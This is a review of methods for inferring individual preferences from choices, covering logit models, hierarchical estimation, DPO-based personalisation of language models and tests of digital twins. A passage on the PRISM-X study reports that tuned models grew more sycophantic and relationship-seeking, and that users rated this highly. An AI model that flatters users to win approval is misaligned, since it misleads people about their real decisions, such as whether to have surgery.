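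The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a plausible conjecture. The other claims are proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The argument also applies to the smoker's statement about quitting, because talking is behaviour too. To use the statement as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

That is a modest assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann think that a few like it, with enough data, could be sufficient. They note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must already share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Suppose an adviser assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they want it, and that their mistakes are random. Daily cigarette purchases would then rule out both the smoker who wants nothing, who would buy on some mornings and not on others, and the smoker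 who wants the opposite, who would usually stay away from the shop.

A smoker's past choices do not rule out that they simply want to smoke. An adviser that assumes people's mistakes are random would conclude that the smoker has no real wish to quit, because random mistakes cannot explain buying cigarettes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that repeated mistakes cause methods of this kind to draw wrong conclusions. They also cite work that estimates particular biases, such as undervaluing the future, along with what the person wants. Further evidence could help, such as whether the smoker pays for a course to help them stop.

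The argument is a strong objection to inferring what people want from their behaviour without any assumptions, but a weaker objection to giving advice. An adviser only has to place Ines above or below the 0.9 threshold, and it can ask her. It should still tell her what it assumes about her mistakes, because her past choices can't show whether those assumptions are right.

### When more engagement means less benefit

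Online platforms have far more data about choices than any supermarket, and many use it to show people more of what keeps them watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could assume the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

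Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. After each video, there is some chance that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing what the impulsive self is likely to do. The platform's only goal in the model is to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from chasing advertising money.

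The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A user wants to watch five videos on average. Each of those is worth 2 to them, any further videos are worth nothing, and every video takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere. If the user continues on impulse with probability *c* each time they want to stop, they watch *c*/(1 − *c*) unwanted videos on average before leaving.

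| Chance of impulsive continuation | Videos wanted | Unwanted extras | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to resist, viewing rises from five to nine videos while the benefit falls from 5 to 1. At 90%, the considered self expects a visit to do more harm than good and stops opening the app. A platform that tracked viewing time would see steady growth until it lost the user. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

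Better videos can also increase viewing. If the platform improved its selection so that the user wanted nine videos and watched none on impulse, the total would again be nine, but the benefit would be 9 instead of 1. Viewing time can't distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a small amount of additional data could help a platform tell them apart. In their model, only the considered self decides whether to open the app, so that decision is better evidence of what someone wants than the length of the visit.

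### Judging what is better when choices conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. Many people would agree, but Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices alone can't show whether this is right. Suppose someone plans on Monday to spend Tuesday evening reading, but watches videos instead. One view is that Monday's choice is the better guide to the person's preferences because they were not yet tempted. Another is that people only fully appreciate a pleasure when it is in front of them, and that the person was overthinking the decision on Monday.

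Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that does not favour choices made in some circumstances over choices made in others. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The circumstances here are those that can affect a choice without changing what the options are worth, such as when the person decides or which option is the default. For example, someone might pay up to £20 for a concert ticket after seeing a low number and up to £30 after seeing a high one. At £15 they buy it either way, so buying is unambiguously better. At £35 they never buy it, so keeping the money is unambiguously better. At £25 they buy it only after seeing the high number, so the rule does not rank the two options.

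The rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. It also never contradicts a choice that it counts as evidence. But it often gives no answer, including in the case of the reader who watched videos. An adviser can get more answers by excluding some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated, and Bernheim and Rangel want anyone who does this to give explicit reasons. Excluding every impulsive choice would bring the rule close to Kleinberg and colleagues' view, but the adviser would need reasons from outside the record of choices to do so.

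To apply the rule to Ines, an adviser would need to know what she would choose on the day of her diagnosis and after a month's thought, both when the surgeon presents the operation as the normal course and when the surgeon presents it as one option among several. She will decide once, in one set of circumstances, so the adviser would have to predict the other choices.

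## How can preferences be estimated from a few observations?

An adviser can use a statistical model of choice to predict choices it has not observed. Such a model adds two assumptions to revealed-preference theory. The first is that a particular formula describes how often people choose something other than the option that looks best for them. The second is that people resemble each other to some degree, so an adviser that knows little about Ines can start from what it knows about patients in general.

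### The logit formula

In a random-utility model, the utility of an option has two parts:

U(option) = V(option) + ε(option)

V is the part an analyst can work out from the available facts, and ε, the noise, is everything else. The person chooses the option with the highest total, but the analyst can't see ε and so can only calculate a probability. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) sets out the version that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. If the noise is independent across options and follows a particular curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit formula:

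P(A) = exp(s·V(A)) / Σ exp(s·V(option))

The sum runs over all the options, and *s* is a number that gets larger as the noise gets smaller. With two options, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·[V(A) − V(B)]))

This is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Developers of language models use it to describe which of two answers a rater will prefer.

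For Ines, surgery has an expected utility of 0.9 and declining has 0.6. If *s* is 10, the chance that she chooses surgery is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 95%. For Li, whose *u* is 0.88, the two options are almost equally good and the chance is 55%. Tomas would be better off declining, but the formula still gives him a 38% chance of choosing surgery. With less noise, at *s* = 50, Li's chance rises to 73% and Tomas's falls to 8%.

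When options differ in several ways, V is usually a weighted sum. Someone comparing jobs might have V = 0.4 × salary in tens of thousands of pounds − 0.02 × minutes of daily commuting. Dividing 0.02 by 0.4 gives a trade-off weight of 0.05, so this person would give up £500 a year to save a minute a day. Choices alone can't separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise, because doubling every weight and halving *s* gives the same probabilities. Doing so doesn't change the ratio between two weights.

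An analyst estimates the weights by looking for the values that make the person's actual choices most probable. This works badly with only one choice. If Ines chooses surgery, the probability of that choice keeps rising as her *u* falls, so the best fit is a *u* of 0, which would mean she finds her chronic condition as bad as severe permanent disability.

The source of the noise doesn't change the formula, but it may change the right advice. Psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce treated choice as partly random. McFadden assumed that people choose deterministically, and that the noise consists of things the analyst doesn't know about them or their options. Suppose Ines declines an operation that the model expected her to accept. If choice is partly random, she may have made a slip, and an adviser could suggest that she think again. On McFadden's view, she may have a reason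 that the model leaves out, such as a parent who needs her care, and the adviser should ask about it.

Neither view covers repeated mistakes like the smoker's, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that random noise helps explain human behaviour in several datasets.

The logit formula also goes wrong when two options are nearly identical, because it assumes that the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available. For example, a patient might be equally likely to choose surgery or tablets. If a second hospital then offers the same surgery, the formula gives each of the three options a one-in-three chance. The chance of surgery rises from a half to two-thirds, even though the patient is still choosing between the same two treatments. Nested logit models fix this by grouping similar options. Mixed logit models fix it by letting tastes vary across the population,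 which also helps when there is little data on each person.

### Starting from the population

CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide to statistical software, explains that analysts can estimate each person's weights separately only if they have many choices from each person, which they rarely do. The usual alternative is a hierarchical model, which has two levels. The upper level describes how weights vary across the population, and the lower level describes how one person's weights produce that person's choices. Bayes' rule combines them:

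P(weights given choices) ∝ P(choices given weights) × P(weights in the population)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Weights that are common in the population start with a higher probability, and each choice the person makes shifts the estimate towards the weights that make that choice most likely.

The surgery decision provides a simple example, again with invented numbers. Suppose *u* averages 0.80 among patients with this condition, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An adviser asks Tomas a standard-gamble question, and answers to such questions typically miss a person's true *u* by 0.10. If both the population and the errors follow normal curves, the best estimate after *n* answers is

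estimate = w × (average answer) + (1 − w) × 0.80

where w = 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²/n)

| Answers from Tomas | Weight on his answers | Estimate of *u* | Standard deviation | Chance that *u* is above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 25% |
| One answer of 0.95 | 69% | 0.904 | 0.083 | 52% |
| Four answers averaging 0.95 | 90% | 0.935 | 0.047 | 77% |

Before Tomas answers, the adviser would recommend surgery to him, as it would to any patient. After one answer he is almost exactly on the threshold, and after four he is probably better off declining. Ines needs fewer questions. If her first answer is 0.60, the adviser estimates her *u* at 0.66, with about a 0.2% chance that it is above 0.9.

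The normal curve is an approximation that puts about 9% of patients above 1, which would mean they prefer the chronic condition to full health. Cutting the curve off at 1 changes the three chances in the table to about 18%, 45% and 75%. The estimate also assumes that the four answers have independent errors. If the adviser asked Tomas the same question four times in five minutes, he would probably repeat himself, and the last three answers would add very little.

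Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. *A Quantitative Approach to the Prioritization of Zoonotic Diseases in North America*, a survey of health professionals, explains that the pull weakens as people in the population differ more from one another. If patients' values of *u* had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15, one answer of 0.95 would move Tomas's estimate only to 0.83, with a 6% chance that his true value is above 0.9, because the model would attribute most of the gap between his answer and the average to error. That makes sense for most patients who give such an answer, but it would be wrong for a patient who really is unusual.

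In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) measured how quickly such estimates improve. They simulated customers with known tastes, which had a standard deviation of 1 across the population, and compared those tastes with the model's estimates.

| Choices observed per customer | Average error in a taste weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | about 0.45 |
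| 20 | about 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.25 |

Revelt and Train then applied the method to 361 real households, which had each made 8 to 12 choices between four hypothetical electricity suppliers. The average household would pay about a fifth to a quarter of a cent more per kilowatt-hour for a contract one year shorter, but one household's choices indicated that it wanted a long contract. They held back each household's last choice and predicted it from the earlier ones. Using the earlier choices raised the average predicted probability of the household's actual choice from 0.35 to 0.50.

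The prediction got worse for 101 households, by an average of 0.11. One possible reason is that the researchers made the choices quite different from one another, so the last one may have involved a trade-off that the household had not faced before. An adviser helping with a first-time decision will often have the same problem.

Medical researchers also use hierarchical models for serious decisions. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* estimated individual weights for tests during pregnancy. In *Patient and physician treatment preferences in relapsed/refractory follicular lymphoma*, 195 people with a blood cancer that had returned or resisted treatment each made 12 choices, each between two treatments. The researchers chose their sample size to make the group's average weights precise, but 12 choices provide much less information about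 how one patient weighs the seven features on which the treatments differed. The individual estimates therefore probably rely heavily on the other patients' choices.

### Plans over time and more flexible utilities

A person often accepts something unpleasant now for the sake of later. A model that looked only at this month's pay might conclude that a trainee doctor doesn't care about money. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with this by inferring what someone wants from a sequence of actions. It values each action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

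Q(situation, action) = reward now + δ × expected value of the next situation

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is lower for people who care less about the future. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists independently developed closely related models. In these models, the probability of each action follows the logit formula with Q in place of V.

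The largest published application of this method that its researchers know of is in Google Maps. They used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The method can also predict behaviour in situations with no close precedent. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what people would do under a lower tax, so economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate a lower tax.

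Inverse reinforcement learning still can't separate what people want from what they believe, so the analyst has to know or assume what results people expected from their actions.

Gaussian-process preference learning drops the assumption that each extra unit of an attribute matters equally. A weighted sum treats every extra minute of commuting as equally bad, but a person might hardly notice the difference between 10 and 20 minutes and refuse any job more than an hour away. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains how to work with a probability distribution over utility functions instead of fixing their shape in advance. Each choice rules out some functions and makes others more likely. The estimate stays uncertain where the person has made no similar choices, which an adviser needs to know before relying on it.

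### How a language model learns a vector for each user

Preferences can also be estimated from people's choices between a language model's answers. In the usual training data, a rater reads a user's message and picks which of two answers they prefer. Assuming these choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, developers can train a reward model that scores each answer. They can then adjust the language model to write high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model.

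A method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the original language model writes answer *y*, and π(y|x) for the same probability after training. For any reward model, the best language model that stays close to the original satisfies

reward(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. That leaves a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

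L = −log σ( β · log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other one.

Ordinary DPO pools everyone's comparisons. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that this amounts to a vote. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two answers, a model that fits the data perfectly predicts a 70% chance that any given person prefers it, even someone who always wants the shorter one.

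Their method, P-DPO, gives each user a vector, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the language model. In one version, the vector for user *i* is a shared vector plus a personal offset:

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

In another approach, each user's vector eᵢ is a weighted sum of a small number of shared vectors V, with weights wᵢ specific to that user, so that eᵢ = V·wᵢ. This resembles a hierarchical model, because people with similar tastes contribute to the same shared vectors. The software places the user's vector in front of the prompt, where it acts like a few extra words that have no ordinary meaning but change how the model answers.

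Training then minimises a mixture of two losses:

α · L(with the user's own vector) + (1 − α) · L(with the generic vector e₀)

Each L is the DPO loss above, with the vector added to the trained model's input. Both terms use the same comparisons. The first fits the model to the person who gave the rating, and the second keeps a usable default for people who are new to the system.

Suppose one user prefers a short answer to a long one, and β is 0.5. With this user's vector, the trained model is eight times as likely as the original to write the short answer and half as likely to write the long one, so the combined ratio is 16. Raising 16 to the power 0.5 gives 4, so the predicted chance that the user prefers the short answer is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. With the generic vector, the model is half as likely as the original to write the short answer and twice as likely to write the long one, so the predicted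 chance is 33%. The losses are 0.22 and 1.10, and with α at 0.5 their weighted total is 0.66. Training can lower the first loss by changing this user's vector, but the second stays high if most other users prefer long answers.

Li and colleagues tested this on ten raters of summaries, relabelling the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, learned to write longer summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because an empty answer is the shortest possible and the data contained no sign that an answer could be too short. A real person who picks the shorter summary almost certainly still wants a summary, so an adviser should be wary of applying a learned preference to cases far from the choices it was learned from.

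Other methods learn a few weights for each user instead of a vector of thousands of numbers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) describes each user by weights on shared reward functions and estimates those weights from 10 responses. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to default GPT-4o answers 67% of the time. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) also gives a range of plausible weights based on the user's choices. In simulations, its 90% ranges contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the ranges may be less reliable for real people. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a few comparisons with unrated answers, predicts how each user would judge them, and trains on those predictions too.

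None of these methods can do much for someone who has given no feedback. P-DPO assigns a new user the generic vector, although it can also use a written description of what the user wants. If Ines opened such an assistant for the first time, it would respond to her much as a pooled model would.

### A blind test with 530 people

Li and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o to judge whether their personalised answers were better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked the people themselves. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. All were versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and three used the version with eight billion parameters:

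- the generic model, with no further training
- a model with pooled tuning, which used DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a model with individual tuning, which used P-DPO and a vector for each person
- a model with prompting, which received a written description of the person, based on either demographic facts or a GPT-4o summary of their profile and past ratings. Some participants got the eight-billion version and others a larger one with 70 billion parameters.

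Each person wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked with each model for a few minutes and rated the conversations from 0 to 100. They did this four times, first on any topic and then, in random order, on their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Conversation rating, compared with generic |
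|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Individual tuning ranked first, but pooled tuning achieved about three-quarters of the same improvement in ratings over the generic model. The difference in first choices between the two tuned models was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference in ratings was significant but only about 1.5 points out of 100. People said they would pay 10 cents a week more for individual tuning than for pooled.

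The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about current assistants. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better in frontier models, which they did not test. The prompted models also wrote the shortest answers, and every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, most of prompting's disadvantage disappeared and the advantage of pooled tuning shrank. Individual tuning still clearly outperformed the generic model, so the vectors probably capture something besides a preference for longer answers.

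Tuning made the models more sycophantic. GPT-5.4 graded them from 1 to 10, and the two tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user, such as by claiming shared experiences. Even after allowing for length, people gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, and each extra point of sycophancy added about 2.3 points to the rating. A system that learns from such ratings could treat a wish for agreement as a preference about the decision itself. If Tomas enjoys hearing that he is right to refuse surgery, his high rating shows that he liked the conversation but doesn't show whether refusing is best for him.

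People's behaviour poorly predicted which model they liked. The model someone wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they ranked or rated highest only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant from their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from an AI. The simulated users' overall ranking of the four models correlated with the real ranking at 0.98 or above, but the simulations were much worse at predicting a particular person's favourite model.

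| Who picked the favourite | Matched the person's own top-ranked model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's real conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings in the same session | 68.8% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. It also agreed with the models far more than real people did, and avoided subjects that real people raised, such as abortion. The experiment did not test more advanced simulators. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also did poorly on a related task. Their scores for personalised answers correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, though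 trained human judges agreed only moderately with each other.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of learning their preferences. Active methods, in which people state what they want or rate answers, scored 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or bodily responses, scored 52.5. Chat history was one of the passive methods people found useful, but they rated it lower on how much control it left them. If Ines feels the same, she may accept a direct question about surgery more readily than a guess based on her messages.

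### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Asking people what they want works only if they can describe it in terms an adviser can use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on 1,396 of the original PRISM participants. Before using any models, these people had said how important seven qualities were to them in an AI's answers, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers. These came from models available in 2023 and were meant to be under 50 words, so the results may not carry over to current assistants.

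On average, people's stated priorities did not predict which measurable features of the text they rewarded. For example, people who put factuality first did not give noticeably more credit to answers with more names and numbers, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found factual. So people may know which qualities matter to them without knowing which features of an answer make it seem to have those qualities.

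Answer length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. This link was weaker for people who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments on other conversations, so a specific request was more informative about a person's length preference than a general ranking of values.

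Chen, Zheng and Zhu then predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation that had not been given to the model. A simple pooled model was right for 65.8% of pairs. They tried adding several kinds of information about the person and, separately, using a more flexible pooled model without that information.

| Change to the simple pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
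|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add the person's own feature weights, from their other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

No other kind of personal information added more than 0.13 points, so a company could improve its predictions more by better understanding what people generally like than by collecting these records about each user.

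### Why real differences may not improve predictions

Despite these small gains, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found stable differences between people in how they weighted several features, especially length. On their scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But the typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at just 0.021 on average.

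To check whether real differences could produce such a low figure, they simulated people who differed by the amounts they had estimated. For length, the correlation between halves was still only 0.044. Under the shrinkage formula from the surgery example, this implies that the error in each half's estimate was nearly five times as large as the real differences between people. Even with all six conversations, a hierarchical model would give a person's own ratings a weight of only about 8% and the population average 92%. By comparison, one answer from Tomas received a weight of 69%. If every conversation were equally informative, a person's own ratings would count as much as the average after about 65 conversations.

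Knowing each person's weights exactly might not change many predictions of which answer they prefer. If the weights follow a normal curve, about 91% of people give length a positive weight. The pooled model would correctly predict that these people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, even if it got the strength of that preference wrong. Consistent with this, using each person's own feature weights slightly improved predictions of the scores they gave, but not of which answer they preferred.

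Both obstacles are smaller in the surgery example. A quarter of the invented patients should decline the operation, so a pooled recommendation would be wrong for many people, and asking about *u* directly gives a much smaller error than inferring a weight from ratings of varied conversations. Revelt and Train's households were also a favourable case, because they differed widely in what they wanted and the researchers had designed the choices to reveal a few trade-offs. An assistant that waits to learn Ines's preferences from ordinary conversations is closer to the PRISM case, and it may know little more about her after six conversations than before the first.

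## How well do language models predict a particular person's answers?

A digital twin usually starts with a long interview or hundreds of survey answers from one person, which is much more information than an assistant gets from a few ordinary conversations. Since 2024, researchers have compared twins with several thousand real people. Two of their best-known results, a score of 85% and a correlation of about 0.20, seem to contradict each other.

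### How researchers build a twin

The simplest method is to put a person's record into a language model's prompt. Park and colleagues gave the model a person's interview transcript and up to four survey questions, and instructed it to answer as that person would. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The model stays the same, so it can simulate a different person when the transcript is replaced.

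The other method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. One person rarely provides enough answers for this, so researchers usually fine-tune a single model on many people's records and answers, then put the individual's record in the prompt as before.

A fair test must withhold the answers from the model. Park and colleagues removed each target question from the survey data in the prompt, and for personality tests they removed every answer about the same trait. They also checked 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions too similar to something the interviewer had asked. Even so, the interview transcripts contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An adviser reading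 Ines's messages could fairly use clues like this, but they are more helpful for predicting facts about her life than what she would want in a new situation.

### What the 85% score measures

The 85% comes from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains that the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the same people did two weeks later. The figure is easy to mistake for the share of answers the twins got right, and Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, quote it that way. It is a normalised score:

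normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own retest accuracy

The revised version, with Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The last column below divides each of them by people's own 79.5%.

| Prediction | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
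| Twin given other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A prediction that ignores the person already gets a normalised score of 75%, so a twin's knowledge of the individual can add at most 25 points to that. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that demographic twins scored about 70% in the 2024 version, about 15 points below interview twins. In the revised version, the gap was 11 points. Changing from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the interview twins' normalised score by only about two points, although the two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions.

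A small part of the interview provided most of its benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when a bullet-point summary replaced the transcript, so the twins' accuracy depended mainly on what people said and hardly at all on their wording.

The records also improved predictions of personality scores. The correlation with people's actual scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test. But the records did not help predict choices in five games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the full record had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 from predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. When people played again, their choices differed from their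 first by 0.21 on average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected its data.

### Nineteen new studies

Outside researchers could not download Park and colleagues' interviews, so Twin-2K-500 became the main public test. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Database Report*) built this dataset by surveying 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025. The survey took each person about 2.4 hours and covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and purchases, along with classic experiments on biases in judgement. The digital twins, run on GPT-4.1-mini, scored about 72% when predicting people's answers to those experiments, or 88% after normalisation,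 much like Park and colleagues' twins.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance. Each participant's twin was GPT-4.1 with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

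Peng and colleagues used two main scores, accuracy and correlation. To calculate accuracy, they divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers across participants, separately for each outcome. It is high when people who gave higher answers than others have twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

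| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy but raised the correlation by about a third. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people of similar background who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off for each.

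An adviser needs to know the value of a person's *u* as well as how it ranks against other people's, because an adviser who knows only that Ines's *u* is lower than Tomas's can't tell whether hers is below 0.9.

Even the better correlation is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They describe five ways in which the twins differed from people:

- Insufficient individuation. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own.
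- Stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographics alone. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of answering as an average woman instead of one particular woman.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
- Ideological bias. Twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
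- Hyper-rationality. Twins tended to know the correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and to choose options that reflected better reasoning.

The twins in the earlier dataset had already shown signs of hyper-rationality. The preprint *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that they always chose the best strategy in a repeated guessing task, while only about 30% of people did. An adviser relying on these twins could underestimate how often someone like Ines needs the odds explained.

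Language models can stereotype people heavily when given only demographic facts about them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest simple statistical baseline, and the larger models stereotyped no less than the smaller ones.

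Park and colleagues responded to the five distortions in their revised version. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts, its answers matched a generic simulation's 75% of the time and the actual person's 61% of the time. When it had the interview and survey, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The full record also reduced stereotyping, but not hyper-rationality in the money games. So a twin can be more than a stereotype, at least on questions like those in the General Social Survey.

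### Splitting an answer into four parts

Ahn and colleagues divide each answer into parts, which shows what a twin has and hasn't predicted. For example, a survey might ask Ines how much a three-month recovery would bother her, on a scale from 0 to 100, and she might answer 80.

| Part | What it is | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | The average person's answer to this question | 50 |
| Person signal | How much higher or lower this person answers in general | +4 |
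| Person-by-item signal | This person's lasting reaction to this particular question | +20 |
| Noise | Whatever would change if someone asked again | +6 |
| Total | | 80 |

The last three parts add up to her deviation from the item mean, which is +30. Her single answer doesn't show how much of that is noise. A repeated answer helps, because the person signal and the person-by-item signal, together called the stable signal, stay the same while the noise changes. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance:

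correlation = Var(stable signal) / [Var(stable signal) + Var(noise)]

In Twin-2K-500, people answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart, and their deviations on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.612. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8%. Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 were person-by-item signal, which is how a person reacts to particular questions, and only 6.4 were person signal, which is a general tendency to answer high or low. Knowing that Ines tends to give high answers would help little in predicting how she feels about a long recovery.

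GPT-4.1-mini's predictions explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations, about 9% of the maximum possible. They recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They didn't recover all of it because they contain noise too.

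### Why 85% and 0.20 can both be right

A model can score well on accuracy by predicting the mean answer to each item. In Twin-2K-500, this reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, so a normalised score of 85% is possible with very little information about any individual.

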